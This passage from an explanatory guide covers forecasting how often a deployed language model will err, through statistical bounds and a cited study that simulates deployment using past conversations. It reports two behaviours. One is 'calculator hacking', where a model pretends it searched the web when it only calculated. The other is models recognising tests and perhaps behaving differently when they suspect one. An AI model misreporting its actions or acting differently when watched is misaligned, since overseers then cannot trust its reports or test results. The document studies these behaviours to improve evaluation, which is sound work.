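where m is the number of versions of each ticket and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 300 drafts answer 30 tickets in ten versions each and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so they are worth about 55 and the bound rises to more than 5%. Checking matters as well. If the person who reads the drafts misses one bad promise in five, the bound for 300 drafts goes from 1% to about 1.25%.

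The bound holds only if the test tickets resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of customers write in Spanish and the test includes no Spanish tickets. All of their tickets could fail, and the overall failure rate could be almost 3% (2,980 in 100,000). Adding more English tickets to the test wouldn't lower that figure by much. The company can draw its test tickets at random from last month's real ones, then add extra tickets from rare classes and score those separately.

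### Simulating deployment with past conversations

OpenAI has used this idea on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave before anyone can use it:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
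2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count each known kind with a fixed automatic grader.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the release. For the earlier models, they made the comparison in hindsight.

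When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's older method uses prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past and covers fewer categories. On those categories, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and almost any sensible forecast would reflect this. A stricter test compares the simulation with a baseline that assumes each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4 the simulation beat this baseline on 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It did better than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least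 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method therefore seems most useful for spotting large changes.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that if the two environments had matched, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

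A miss like that barely changes the Brier score. Over 100,000 conversations, it raises the total only from 35.19 to 35.20, because both forecasts are so close to zero. For rare events, a forecaster should use the logarithmic score, which adds −log(q) when the event happens and −log(1 − q) when it doesn't. The same miss raises the total logarithmic score from about 315 to 388. Williams and colleagues used a score of this kind for their main tests.

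The simulation can miss failures that are too rare to appear in its sample. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. People also change what they ask. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the life of a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to its system prompts may explain part of this. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

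The help desk can copy the method with a few hundred tickets. When the provider announces a new version, the employee runs a random sample of last month's tickets through it with the company's real prompt and software, writes down the expected error rate, and checks a sample of live answers a few weeks later. The forecast should be closer to the live error rate than last month's rate is.

### When a model suspects a test

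All of these bounds depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The model could therefore tell them apart when asked, but this doesn't show whether it does so unprompted.

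A more recent LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), quotes a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

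In the worst case, a model never fails when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects a test in 43% of 300 test drafts, only the other 171 are informative, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If it suspects a test in 99% of them, only three are informative, and the bound is 63%.

Nothing suggests that sorting tickets is close to this worst case, and the problem probably matters more for replies that can grant money or access. The precaution takes little effort in any case. Real tickets in the real prompt give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than 80 neat sentences that differ in one feature at a time. In OpenAI's simulations, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real conversations.

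### When to test again

A forecast applies to one model, one prompt and one mix of queries. The company should keep its test tickets and scored forecasts together, and repeat the test when any of these happens:

- **The provider releases a new model version, or changes the current one without renaming it.** Neighbouring checkpoints of one model can behave very differently on the same test.
- **Someone adds, removes, relabels or reorders demonstrations.**
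- **Someone edits the instruction or the layout of the prompt.**
- **A new kind of query appears,** such as tickets in another language, about a new product or from a week with a billing fault. The old tickets can't cover it, so the employee has to write or collect new ones and make a separate forecast.
- **The software around the model changes,** for example when the model gains a tool that can issue refunds.
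- **The error rate in live use falls outside the range that the employee wrote down.**
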